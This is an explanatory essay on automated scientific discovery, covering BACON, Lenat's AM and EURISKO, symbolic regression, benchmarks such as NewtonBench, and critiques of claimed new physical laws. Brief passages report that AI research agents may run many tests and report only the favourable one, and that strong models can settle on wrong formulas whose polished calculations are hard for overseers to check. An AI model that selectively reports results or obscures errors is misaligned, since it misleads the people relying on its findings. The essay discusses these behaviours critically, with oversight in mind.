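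Later work by one of BACON's builders supports his emphasis on evaluation. In *Discovering empirical equations from robot-collected data*, Huang and Zytkow (1997) had a robot arm roll nine cylinders of different mass down a ramp at five angles, 50 times each. A program much like BACON.3 then looked for a formula linking rolling time to angle, considering 46 equations for each cylinder. Several equations fitted some of the cylinders, but the best one varied from cylinder to cylinder, and none was acceptable for all nine.

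Huang and Zytkow had to relax the rule, keeping any equation that passed for at least two thirds of the cylinders. After they also included mass, the three best formulas fitted almost equally well. All three fitted much better than the equation from classical mechanics, probably because they absorbed effects such as friction and sliding, which that equation ignores. Each formula also had four adjustable constants, while the mechanical equation had none. The researchers concluded that an automated discovery system may need much more knowledge to choose between such formulas.

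*Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2022) shows that above a certain level of noise, no method can identify the true formula from the data, whatever rule it uses to judge formulas. Above that level, a trivial formula describes the measurements more economically than the true one. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) adds that close to this limit, several quite different formulas can describe the same data. The data might still reveal which variables matter, but *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression* (2026) describes this as an open question.

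### What people had still chosen

Nobody had chosen Schaffer's data to suit BACON, but in every case a physicist had already picked the two variables, made the measurements and judged them good enough to publish. A few cases leave out points that the scientist had identified as not fitting the formula, according to *Function Finding* (1990) in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which still hosts the data.

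Every case also contained a relationship that a physicist believed in, so the test doesn't show how often BACON or E* would report a law in data that contain none. That rate may be more important to someone searching a large set of unexplained measurements.

The journal's data still ruled out some of the methods researchers had built into their programs. To find laws with several variables, BACON needs data collected by changing one quantity at a time, and Schaffer found very little of it. Other programs rejected any formula whose units did not balance. That rule would almost always have excluded the physicist's own formula, because scientists often used makeshift units. Ohm, for example, recorded resistance in inches, as the length of a strip of metal.

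### The arithmetic of chance fits

A hypothetical example shows how much it helps to know the right two variables. Suppose someone measures 20 quantities without knowing which are related. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible pairs, and the six power laws for each pair make 1,140 candidate laws. If one percent of them fit by chance, the person should expect about 11 spurious laws. Even if a true law is among the candidates, the person has no way to distinguish it from the spurious ones.

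If a person can name the right pair, only six candidate laws remain, and the expected number of spurious laws is 0.06. Without that knowledge, the test would have to be 190 times stricter to give the same protection, passing only one spurious candidate in 19,000. The physicists in Schaffer's sample had already provided this protection by naming the pair before BACON started.

New data can also provide it. If the person measures everything again and tests only the 11 survivors, about 0.1 of them should pass a second time by chance. This works only for accidental fits. Two quantities may rise together because both depend on temperature, for example, and a formula relating them will probably pass again if the temperature varies in the same way.

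The calculation also requires knowing how many candidates the search started with. Chance alone would produce eleven survivors from 1,140 candidates, while three survivors from six would be strong evidence. AI systems that do research often leave this number out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that an agent may try many tests and report the one that passes, and that typical systems keep no record of the comparisons they discard. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a similar risk in machine learning research, where a system can quickly produce many candidate results and select the most favourable.

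*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes requiring AI scientists to register their hypotheses in a public, machine-readable repository before they run any simulation or automated laboratory test. Like Schaffer's rule, this would prevent a system from choosing its hypothesis after seeing the results. But a system could register all 1,140 candidates in advance and still find about 11 spurious laws, so a reader would need to see every registered hypothesis, including the ones that failed.

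## Why was AM so hard to reproduce?

AM was hard to reproduce because its published description left out much of what made it work. Douglas Lenat wrote AM at Stanford University for his doctoral thesis. Unlike BACON, which looked for formulas in measurements, AM invented mathematical concepts and proposed conjectures about them. From elementary ideas about sets, it reached numbers, prime numbers and the conjecture that every whole number above 1 can be factored into primes in only one way. Mathematicians had known all of this for centuries, but AM started from so little that researchers argued for years about how it got there.

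### How AM chose what to do

Lenat (1976) gave the program AM definitions of 115 concepts, such as equality, deletion and the union of two sets. None concerned numbers or proofs. Each concept had about 25 slots, for its definition, examples, generalizations, worth and so on, and most started out empty. AM worked entirely by filling in slots, using about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. If filling a slot produced a promising new concept, AM gave that concept its own slots.

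AM kept its possible tasks, such as finding examples of prime numbers, on an agenda, a list ordered by priority. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) gives a typical rule: if AM finds very few examples of a concept, it should add the task of generalizing that concept, because a slightly looser one might be more interesting. AM stored this reason with the task and combined all of a task's reasons into a numerical rating. It then worked on the highest-rated task, spending more time on tasks with better reasons.

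In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 new concepts, about half of which were well known in mathematics. Some of the others were useless, such as an operation that tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a set.

### From equality to prime numbers

AM's route to numbers began with equality. It looked for pairs of equal collections and found very few, so the rule about rare examples added the task of generalizing equality. One generalization tested whether two collections have the same length.

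The next step, as Haase explains in *Discovery Systems* (1987), used a rule called CANONIZE. Given a strict test and a looser one, the rule looked for a function f such that two things pass the looser test exactly when f turns them into things that pass the strict one. Here the strict test was equality and the looser one was having the same length, so f had to make two lists equal exactly when their lengths matched. AM's function replaced every element with the symbol T, so (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both became (T, T, T). This gave AM one standard list for each length, and Lenat named these lists "Numbers".

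Operations on collections then became arithmetic. Joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives (T, T, T, T, T), which represents 2 + 3 = 5. AM also arrived at multiplication. Another heuristic was to look at the inverse of any interesting function, and the inverse of multiplication splits a number into its factors.

Lenat explains the step to primes with a rule that applies to any function whose results can be ordered. The rule picks out the inputs with the most extreme results. When the function lists a number's divisors, one extreme is the numbers with very few divisors. Apart from 1, the numbers with the fewest are the primes, which have exactly two. AM then conjectured unique factorization from examples, but it had no way to prove anything.

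AM also proposed the opposite extreme from the primes, numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat writes that several of AM's concepts were new to him, though not to mathematics. These concepts are better evidence for the program than the primes are, because he cannot have written the rules with them in mind.

Haase, who had rebuilt part of AM, describes a different route to the primes. In his account, AM found that some but not most factorizations were pairs, made those pairs a new concept, and looked at which numbers produced them. He also writes that AM reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, after finding that sums of primes were exactly the even numbers. That can't be quite right, since 2 + 3 = 5, which is odd. AM may have reached the primes by both routes, but readers can't tell from the published accounts.

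### What the description left out

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider problem in AI, where researchers were building impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas in them. They examined Lenat's description of AM in detail and found several places where it was vague or seemed inconsistent.

One difficulty was working out how AM ran its rules. Lenat had written that picking the top task and trying to carry it out was "the whole control structure". But some rules applied only after AM had tried something else, and this doesn't explain how the program could check that. Other rules used terms that Lenat never defined. For example, Rule 218 applied when two expressions were "structurally similar", and a programmer trying to rebuild AM would have had to guess how similar they had to be.

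The user could also affect a run, because Rule 2 raised the priority of any task involving a concept the user had recently mentioned. When Lenat was at the keyboard, his interest in a concept could make AM spend more time on it. A list of rules doesn't show how often this happened.

In a draft reply, Lenat conceded many of the details. He had left some conditions out of the printed rules. He had often coded several rules as a single block, so the 243 rules he listed were about 150 in the program, some of them very large. AM ran the rules for each task twice and kept a detailed record of what they had done, so a rule could depend on earlier attempts. Lenat maintained that he had described the control structure correctly and that only the rules needed more detail.

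Lenat's most important concession was about AM's procedures for writing and testing small programs in LISP, the language he had used. Ritchie and Hanna had found these procedures obscure, and Lenat agreed that they were central to how AM worked. Someone who rebuilt AM from the printed rules alone would have left out one of the main things that made it effective.

### Mathematics as short programs

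Lenat originally attributed AM's success to its heuristics. In their published reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) gave much of the credit to LISP, the language in which AM stored each concept as a short piece of code. Lenat had already argued in *EURISKO* (1983) that LISP is so closely related to mathematics that simple edits to the code for one useful concept often produce another.

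Equality shows how blind edits to a program can produce meaningful concepts. In LISP it is natural to define two lists as equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. If a program deletes the condition about first elements, the test checks only that the two lists end at the same point, so it becomes a test for equal length. If the program deletes the condition about the rest of the lists instead, it gets a test of whether two lists begin with the same element.

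AM's search space already contained a lot of mathematical knowledge, although nobody had given the program a concept of numbers. Some of that knowledge came from John McCarthy, who had built ties to the foundations of mathematics into LISP. People had therefore supplied more than the 115 concepts and the heuristics.

Lenat's next project supports this explanation. He tried to make a program discover new heuristics the way AM had discovered concepts, but the same kinds of edits almost always turned a useful heuristic into a useless or harmful one. The method worked only after he designed a new language in which heuristics were shorter and easier to edit. This wasn't a controlled test, because he changed other parts of the program too.

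Lenat also conceded that any system that generates enough short LISP programs will produce some that an observer can read as advanced mathematics. For example, the bags of Ts behave like numbers under addition, but Lenat, not AM, recognized them as numbers.

### EURISKO and the credit for its fleets

The new program, EURISKO, could modify its heuristics as well as its concepts. It became famous for designing the fleets that won Lenat the US championships of Traveller, a space-war game, in 1981 and 1982. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on ships, under rules that filled about 200 pages.

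Lenat added 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. Much of its success came from loopholes. For example, a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, which left enough crew after the first hit.

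Lenat checked the results after about every 12 hours of machine time, deleting heuristics he considered bad and rewarding those he liked. He divided the credit for the 1981 win "about 60/40%" between himself and EURISKO, and said that neither could have won alone. Few builders of discovery programs have been so frank about their own part. But the figure is an estimate, and a run without his intervention would have measured his contribution better.

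EURISKO also rediscovered many of AM's mathematical results with only 50 heuristics. Lenat had worked with the mathematician Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, one of BACON's builders, to condense AM's rules. AM's success therefore didn't depend on the exact rules in the thesis. But this was not an independent reproduction, because Lenat built both programs and everyone involved knew what AM had found.

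### Rebuilding AM and explaining it

Ken Haase, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the most serious attempt at a successor. He built the first version of his program, CYRANO, almost directly from Lenat's descriptions of AM and EURISKO. CYRANO progressed from operations on sets to numbers and operations on numbers, so an outsider could reproduce at least some of the same steps as AM.

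Rebuilding the programs also helped Haase explain why AM stopped making progress. CANONIZE had worked only once, on the step from collections to numbers. It could recognize only a few simple changes to lists, such as adding or reordering elements, and the bags of Ts it produced had no further structure for it to use. In CYRANO, Haase replaced each standard collection with a class, such as all lists with five elements. The program could then, in principle, group those classes into larger ones. He expected this to lead to modular arithmetic, which treats numbers with the same remainder as equivalent, but by March 1987 CYRANO had not reached it.

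Later that year, in *Lenat's AM program*, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich (1987) complained that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain AM. He counted three explanations from Lenat and his co-authors and wrote that nobody had rigorously tested any of them: first the heuristics, then the way AM represented concepts, and finally, for its failure to go further, its lack of everyday knowledge about the world.

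He proposed a fourth, that AM's operations for creating concepts might lead to so many interesting ones that a program could find them by trying everything, without heuristics and in any programming language. His evidence was a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, which applied a set of operations by brute force and found concepts including addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms. It did this without editing the code of its starting concepts, so such editing isn't necessary for reaching arithmetic. But Shen was trying to rediscover AM's concepts and could choose operations that led to them.

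Dietterich's complaint was fair, though Lenat had done some experiments. In one, AM alternated between the best task on its agenda and a random one. Lenat reports that this "only" halved its speed, but that is what one would expect if the random tasks achieved almost nothing. The ranking of tasks therefore probably mattered, which is some evidence against Dietterich's view that heuristics were unimportant.

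### The recovered code

White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* that the code for both programs was found in November 2023. A search for file names that Lenat had printed in his thesis led to an archive of old Stanford files, which had kept Lenat's files private until his death.

People have since run EURISKO. seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for compiling and starting it in Medley Interlisp, a current version of the LISP dialect that Lenat used. White_Flame reports that the program needed almost no changes, and *What people are saying*, a page from the Interlisp project, mentions a video of it running. So the surviving code is complete enough to run, but this doesn't show that it would find the winning fleets or the mathematics again. seveno4's instructions include no such results.

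*Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* (white-flame) provides AM's files but doesn't describe running them. Someone had split one of the original files in two, and another file is much newer than the rest. Even if these files run, they may not be the program that produced the results in the thesis. Stanford's library also has a printout, *AM coding in Interlisp* (Lenat, 1975), made seven months before the thesis appeared, which could help sort out the versions.

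### What an overseer would have needed

An overseer in 1976 could have asked Lenat for AM's code. In his thesis, he told readers where to find the program on a Stanford computer and invited them to "steal" it. To reproduce his results, they would have needed an account on that computer or access to a similar one, and a copy of the exact version that produced them.

The overseer would also have needed a full log of every run, including what the user typed. Lenat printed several traces in the thesis, calling one "nice" and another "unadulterated". A complete set would have shown how typical the good runs were, which rule led AM to the primes, and whether AM gave numbers a higher priority because Lenat had shown an interest in them.

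Finally, the overseer would have needed to rerun AM with different starting concepts. Lenat did some of this himself. When he added concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive there as it had been with sets. He also found that a few concepts, such as equality, had an enormous effect on what AM did.

An outsider could have gone further by changing how a concept was written without changing its meaning. For example, list equality can also be defined as each list being an initial part of the other. Deleting either half of that definition leaves a test of whether one list begins with the other, rather than whether they have the same length. If AM had failed to reach numbers from this definition, that would have been strong evidence that its success depended on how Lenat had written equality in LISP.

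## Do newer equation-finding programs need less help?

Newer equation-finding programs need much less help with the search, but people still prepare most of the inputs. BACON built its formulas mainly from ratios, products and straight lines, while its successors can combine almost any mathematical operations in any order. But they usually start with the right variables and clean data, and some judge answers by criteria that already include some physics. The programs score lower when testers remove this help. The formulas that researchers have proposed as new laws of physics are not yet convincing.

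### Breeding formulas

Many symbolic regression programs store a formula as a tree. For example, ω² − 19.6 cos θ is proportional to the energy of a pendulum one metre long, where θ is its angle and ω its angular velocity. The formula's tree has the minus sign at the top. One branch multiplies ω by itself, and the other multiplies 19.6 by the cosine of θ. The tree has eight nodes, one for each symbol, and the number of nodes is a convenient measure of a formula's length.

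An evolutionary program starts with random formulas, keeps the best and makes new ones from them in two ways. Mutation changes one node, such as by replacing addition with multiplication. Crossover joins part of one formula to part of another.

The best-known demonstration is *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), by the Cornell researchers Schmidt and Lipson. Their program kept 2,048 formulas at a time, each with up to 128 nodes. That limit allows roughly 10¹⁰⁸ formulas, not counting different values for the constants. The *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009) lists the ancestors of one successful formula, the equation of an ellipse. The table gives five of the fourteen steps, with c standing for a constant.

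| Formula | How it arose | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| x + x − c − y | random | 1.42 |
| (x + x)·x − y − c | mutation | 1.02 |
| (x + y − sin x)·y + c·x·x | crossover | 0.069 |
| (x + y − x)·y + c·x·x | mutation | 0.014 |
| y·y + c·x·x | mutation | 0.005 |

In the fourth row, a mutation replaces sin x with x. The two x's in the brackets now cancel, leaving y², so the program has reached the right form by accident and only has to adjust the constant and simplify the expression.

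Because longer formulas can always fit better, the program keeps the most accurate formula at each length, and the user looks for the length at which accuracy jumps. For one of Schmidt and Lipson's pendulums, the jump came at a length of 32 nodes, and formulas almost twice as long were only slightly more accurate. In all their experiments, the formula at the jump was an exact law from the textbooks. That is encouraging, but they could confirm it only because they already knew the laws.

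### Energy laws from recorded pendulums

Schmidt and Lipson filmed carts on an air track, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hung from the end of another and can move chaotically. They wanted the program to find quantities that stay constant as the system moves, such as total energy.

Finding laws by searching for quantities that never change is difficult because infinitely many formulas stay constant for uninteresting reasons. For example, sin²x + cos²x equals 1 whatever x is. In Science News' *Software Scientist*, Lipson says that when they first had an early version of the program look for something that never changed, it returned 42.

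They solved this by requiring a formula to predict how the variables change together. Suppose a cart on springs has position x and velocity v. The recording shows the ratio of small changes in v to small changes in x. The formula v² + 6x² also predicts this ratio, because its value stays constant only if v changes by −6x/v for each unit of change in x. The program compares the predicted ratio with the measured one. The formula sin²x + cos²x fails because it always equals 1, so it predicts nothing about how v changes.

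With this criterion, the program found the energy laws of all the systems, taking a few minutes for a cart and 30 to 40 hours for the double pendulum. When Schmidt and Lipson seeded the search with pieces of the laws it had found for simpler systems, the double pendulum took only 7 to 8 hours. When they removed sine and cosine from the operations the program could use, it described the single pendulum with ω² + 9.71θ² − 0.70θ⁴, which is close to the standard approximation for small swings, ω² + 9.8θ² − 0.82θ⁴.

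This program improves on BACON because it worked from noisy recordings and nobody told it which form the law had. But people still shaped the results in several ways, most of which Schmidt and Lipson describe openly.

The researchers chose the variables, and this largely decided what kind of law the program found. Given only positions, it found that the pendulum moves in a circle. It found energy laws when given velocities, and equations of motion when given accelerations. The cameras recorded the three-dimensional positions of markers, which the researchers converted into the angles that physicists use.

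The researchers also chose which motion to record. When they gave the program only fast, chaotic swings, it settled on conservation of angular momentum, which is roughly true when the pendulum moves so fast that gravity hardly matters. With only slow swings, it found approximations that hold only for small angles. It reached the exact energy law after they combined the two kinds of data. Someone who didn't know the law might not have realized that either set alone was inadequate.

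Finally, they inspected the program's list of about ten formulas and picked one by hand. They had supplied the program with addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine, which include every operation the double pendulum's energy law needs.

### Did the criterion already contain the physics?

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program worked without "any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". The mathematician Christopher Hillar and the neuroscientist Friedrich Sommer disputed this in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2012). They argued that the published criterion cannot work for systems with more than two variables, and that the version that does work contains laws of physics.

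Their first point is a matter of algebra. With more than two variables, the published method uses the measured ratio when it calculates the predicted one. Let p be the measured change in x for each unit of change in y, and let a and b be the rates at which the candidate formula changes with x and with y. The method predicts

(b + ap) / (a + b/p)

which always equals p. If p is 2, a formula with a = 3 and b = 5 predicts 11/5.5 = 2, and a formula with a = −1 and b = 7 predicts 5/2.5 = 2. Every formula gets a perfect score, so the criterion can't tell a law from nonsense. Schmidt and Lipson had worked through the double pendulum's energy law as an example and found that the prediction matched the measurement, but any other formula would have matched too.

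Since the program did find the right laws, Hillar and Sommer infer that it used a different criterion. The most likely candidate compares b/a with the measured ratio, with either a plus or a minus sign. When the two variables are a position and its velocity, one sign gives a consequence of Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics. The other gives Newton's second law, at least for systems whose kinetic energy has a simple form.

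For the cart, one choice of sign leads to v² + 6x², which is proportional to its total energy. The other leads to v² − 6x², which is proportional to its Lagrangian, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, from which physicists can derive the equation of motion. Schmidt and Lipson say in the supplement that they changed the signs to vary the types of law they searched for. Only someone who knows some mechanics would think of changing this setting.

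For a single cart or pendulum, only half of the objection holds. With the energy sign, the condition requires only that the formula's value stay constant over time.

Someone looking for constant quantities could choose that condition without having heard of Hamilton. The opposite sign is harder to defend, because the resulting condition makes little sense except as a way to find Lagrangians. The double pendulum is the worst case. The program cannot have found the pendulum's law using the published criterion, so readers don't know what it was given.

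Hillar and Sommer add that the square of the energy, or any other smooth function of it, also meets the energy condition. The program probably reported the energy itself because it favored short formulas.

*Science* rejected the comment when Hillar and Sommer submitted it. A bibliography entry for their first version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2009), points to a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. The 2012 comment repeats the charge without mentioning the rebuttal.

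Hills and colleagues (2015), in *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data*, openly built physics into a later program. It uses the principle of least action, according to which many physical systems move so that a certain total, calculated from the Lagrangian, is stationary. Hills and colleagues attribute the program's power to this principle, which they describe as knowledge that physicists have distilled over 270 years, rather than to clever construction. They credit Hillar and Sommer with first proposing a score based on the equations that follow from the principle.

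The program correctly predicted the motion of five simulated systems, including a double pendulum. For one of them, an oscillator with a non-linear spring, it found the formula a physicist would write in under five seconds. But its formula for the simple pendulum worked only for swings of the size in the training data, so even a correct general principle didn't guarantee a general law.

### How AI Feynman breaks a problem into pieces

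Before searching for a formula, *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) uses properties that many physical laws share to split a hard problem into easier ones. In Newton's law of gravitation, for example, the force between two bodies depends on nine inputs: the gravitational constant G, the two masses, and three coordinates for each body.

The first step uses the fact that both sides of a physical law must have the same units. This lets the program replace the nine inputs with six unitless ratios, such as one mass divided by the other. It also rescales the force to remove its units.

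The program then trains a neural network to predict the output from the inputs. The network is not the answer, but it lets the program ask what would happen at points that are not in the table. If two bodies both move one metre north, the force between them stays the same. The program can detect this symmetry by adding the same amount to both coordinates and checking that the network's prediction doesn't change. It then replaces the two coordinates with their difference. Doing this for two of the three directions reduces the six ratios to four. (The third direction looks different because the program has already used one of its coordinates to remove the units.)

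The program next uses separability, which means that a formula splits into parts with no variables in common. Here the ratio of the masses multiplies everything else, so the program can solve for it separately. The remaining factor is one divided by a sum of three squares, and its reciprocal is a polynomial, which is easy to fit. When a piece is not a polynomial, the program uses brute force, trying formulas in order of length, which is practical because the pieces are short.

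Udrescu and Tegmark tested the program on 100 equations from the textbook *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, and it found all of them. Eureqa, the software that grew out of Schmidt and Lipson's work, found 71, according to the review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023).

*SynPAT* (2025) points out that the builders treated these equations as training data, which makes a perfect score on them less impressive than it looks. A fairer test was a set of 20 harder equations from other textbooks, which the builders had not used for tuning. The program found 18 of them (90 percent), compared with 3 (15 percent) for the best earlier software.

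But the program had a lot of help on both sets. For each equation, it received 100,000 data points calculated exactly from that equation. The data included every relevant variable and no irrelevant ones, and the program also received each variable's units. It could not have trained its neural network so accurately on a few dozen noisy measurements.

Some of the data could not come from a real experiment. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) notes that the test treats constants of nature as inputs that vary, which favours programs that simplify the problem first, as AI Feynman does. In the gravitation example, G changes from row to row, though physicists can only measure forces at its one actual value.

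### Tests that take away the help

Several groups have since built tests that remove some of this help. Matsubara and colleagues reworked the Feynman equations into a collection called SRSD. They fixed the constants of nature at their real values and drew the other variables from realistic ranges. They also made a second version of all 120 data sets with irrelevant variables added, to test whether programs would use only the relevant ones.

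Irrelevant variables are a serious obstacle because they increase the number of formulas to search. In the earlier example with one variable and one constant, adding four irrelevant variables raises the number of three-operation formulas from 5,120 to 414,720. The number of ten-operation formulas grows by a factor of about 177,000.

Familiarity with existing formulas also helps these programs. Ruan and colleagues' comparison included a program that favours formulas resembling those in Wikipedia. It did reasonably well on the Feynman equations but rarely recovered formulas that people had invented for testing. A language model has an even greater advantage on the Feynman equations, since it has probably read them many times.

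*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent this with 239 problems of two kinds. Some take a familiar equation and solve it for a different variable. For instance, the law of gravitation usually gives the force, but rearranging it gives the distance between the bodies. The physics is the same, but the formula is no longer the one in the textbooks. The other problems add invented terms to known scientific models, so that a system has to use the data to find them. The best system tested got the right form only 31.5 percent of the time.

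That score is out of date because today's models are much stronger. In the newer test by Huang and colleagues, described earlier, GPT-6 often found only part of what people had added to published laws. The two tests use different scales, so comparing their scores doesn't measure progress directly.

In both of these tests, somebody else has collected the data. *NewtonBench* (2025) removes this help too. It contains 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics, each based on an altered law, such as gravity weakening with distance at a different rate. The agent has to choose its own experiments in a simulated world and work out the law from the results. The leading models of 2025 could do this for simple systems, but their success fell sharply as the systems became more complex, and even a little measurement noise hurt their performance.

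Unexpectedly, letting the models run code helped the weaker ones but could make the stronger ones worse. The stronger models tended to stop exploring too early and use the code to refine a formula that was good enough but wrong. An overseer would find the error hard to spot, because the formula comes with careful calculations and fits the data closely.

These tests still give the programs a lot of help. In NewtonBench, the agent knows which quantities it can vary and measure, and a fairly short law is certain to exist. Scientists working on an open problem have neither advantage.

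### Has symbolic regression found any new laws?

Real, Rossini and colleagues (2026) write in *AutoNumerics-Zero* that they know of no previously unknown physical law found by symbolic regression. They made this statement in 2023 and kept it in the version published in 2026. They add that researchers have rarely used the method on real experimental data, and only in specialized situations where the result is hard to check. Their statement does not cover other kinds of AI.

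Eureqa produced some early candidates in biology, but its most convincing test there was a rediscovery. Two scientists from other institutions gave Lipson's group seven equations for how yeast cells process sugar, without saying what they described. The group generated noisy data from the equations, and Eureqa recovered all seven. Because the group didn't know the subject, it could not have used knowledge of yeast to steer the program.

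The biologist Gürol Süel then gave Eureqa real data on cell division and growth in a bacterium. It returned a simpler equation than his own, but Science News reported that scientists were still trying to work out what it meant. Lipson told Cornell Alumni Magazine that his group had struggled for three years to understand equations for a cell. Such equations may be true and can be tested on new data, but without an explanation, nobody can tell where they should stop working.

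#### A formula for the mass of a planet

*A Unified Data-Driven Framework for Efficient Scientific Discovery* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent candidate, a program called FIND. It searched a NASA table of the planets and found 58 formulas. All but one follow from known theory.

Some of these were already built into the data. For example, FIND found that a planet's mass is 0.49 times its density times the cube of its diameter, where geometry gives 0.52. Astronomers calculate a planet's average density from its mass and size, so the program recovered the calculation that had produced the density column, much as BACON did with its sines.

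The exception is a formula that gives a planet's mass as 6.8 × 10²⁶ × (v/t)² kilograms, where v is its escape velocity in metres per second and t is the length of its day in seconds. It fits the data with an R² of 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Xiao and colleagues suggest it may inspire new research, though they note it holds mainly for the large, distant planets and deviates for the small ones, especially Mercury and Venus. The table shows the results of applying the formula to NASA's figures, with masses as multiples of the Earth's.

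| | Jupiter | Saturn | Neptune | Uranus | Earth | Venus | Mars | Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual mass | 318 | 95 | 17 | 15 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| Formula | 317 | 97 | 19 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.00001 |

The formula gives Earth almost twice its actual mass, and Venus less than 1/6,000 of its actual mass. The fuller version, which also subtracts a constant, gives Venus and Mercury negative masses. These errors barely affect R² because it depends on the size of the errors in kilograms, and Jupiter is far heavier than the small planets, so a formula that gave all four rocky planets a mass of zero would score just as well.

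This law is almost certainly spurious. The program tried exponents from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 for five variables, which allows 59,049 combinations, and only four planets had much influence on the score. FIND has a step for removing irrelevant variables, but it kept the length of the day, even though a collision can change that without much affecting a planet's mass. Planets around other stars could provide a proper test if astronomers can measure the rotation speeds of enough of them.

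#### A correction that cancels out

In *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, Xia and Zhang (2026) describe a program that builds a law in stages, using the result of each stage as an input to the next. They first show that it can retrace the path from Kepler's third law to Newton's law of gravitation, and then propose several new relations.

The force on a planet can't be measured directly, so Xia and Zhang calculated the column of forces they needed from the planets' motion, using Newton's second law. The program first found that the force equals m(4π²/T²)R, where m is the planet's mass, T its period and R its distance. This is mass times the acceleration of a body moving in a circle, so it is probably the formula that produced the column. Xia and Zhang correctly say that their calculation didn't use the law of gravitation. The part that came from observation was Kepler's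 third law, which the program found separately and then combined with the first formula.

Their main new result concerns a layer of fluid heated from below. The Nusselt number, Nu, measures how well the moving fluid carries heat, and the Rayleigh number, Ra, measures how strongly the heating drives the motion. Using experimental data from two sources, the program found

log(Nu × A) = ⅓ log(Ra × A³) − 1.2

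where A measures how much the fluid expands because of the temperature difference. Xia and Zhang say that earlier work had overlooked A, and that including it reveals a deeper physical relationship.

But A cancels out. A third of log(A³) is log A, which also appears on the left, so the equation reduces to

log Nu = ⅓ log Ra − 1.2

This makes Nu proportional to the cube root of Ra, which is the classical law. Xia and Zhang say their result is consistent with that law, but it is the same law and predicts the same heat flow for every experiment.

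The new version can still look better on a graph. Multiplying both sides by a quantity that varies between experiments spreads the points out along the line, so the scatter around it seems smaller. But a measured value of Nu that was ten percent above the prediction is still ten percent above it after the multiplication. A reader can find this problem with two lines of algebra, without access to the program or the data.

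The work on pipes is more promising. Using classic measurements of water flowing through rough pipes, the program reproduced a known scaling law, then found a version that brings the data closer to a single curve and improves predictions in the range where the flow is becoming fully turbulent. The new version could be a better summary of the data, though measurements the program hadn't already used would be a stronger test.

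#### New formulas with proofs

The best-established new formulas from symbolic regression are in mathematics. Computers can't calculate an exponential such as 2ˣ exactly with a finite number of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, so they use approximations. Real and colleagues searched for short programs that approximate 2ˣ, starting from empty programs and making random changes. They found one that uses ten operations and is accurate to 14 significant figures, more than a million times as accurate as any earlier approximation of the same length.

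People supplied a lot here too. They chose the function and the four operations, and calculated as many correct examples as the search needed. They reduced the problem to values of x between 0 and 1, using a standard method to extend the result to all other numbers. But nobody knew the answer beforehand, so they could not have supplied it.

They also proved a limit on the error, so they didn't have to rely on a good fit. The proof uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single values, so the limit holds for every input and not just the ones they tested. This is possible because the target is a mathematical function that people can calculate as precisely as they like. For a law of nature, the only data are measurements, and a formula that fits all of them can still fail on the next one.

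## Can a program find its own variables?

Programs can find usable variables in raw recordings, but people often can't tell what those variables mean. The equation-finding programs described so far started with quantities that someone had already chosen. In *Symbolic Pregression*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) point out that with symbolic regression, someone still has to decide which features of the data the equations should describe. Their example is Kepler's work on Mars. A picture of the night sky might have a million pixels, but Kepler needed only the two coordinates of a small reddish dot.

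### From video to equations

Udrescu and Tegmark, who also built AI Feynman, tried to automate this step using simulated videos of a rocket moving across a fixed background. Each frame has 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. They trained three neural networks together. The first compresses a frame into a few numbers, and the second rebuilds the frame from them. The third predicts the next frame's compressed numbers from those of the previous two frames, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the rocket is moving.

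If the rebuilt frames and the predictions are both accurate, the few numbers must contain the rocket's position, but not necessarily as coordinates. Suppose the rocket moves steadily through positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each new position is twice the previous one minus the one before that. The first network could instead produce the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64, which contain the same information and allow equally accurate predictions. The rule for the next number would then be (2∛b − ∛a)³, where a and b are the previous two numbers, in order. Without further guidance, the networks learn a complicated encoding like this because complicated encodings vastly outnumber simple ones.

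Udrescu and Tegmark therefore added penalties for complexity. Training minimizes errors in the rebuilt frames and the predictions, plus a measure of how nonlinear the prediction rule is. For one type of motion, it also minimizes the predicted acceleration. With these penalties, plain positions score better than their cubes. The method also recovered undistorted coordinates from video that the researchers had warped.

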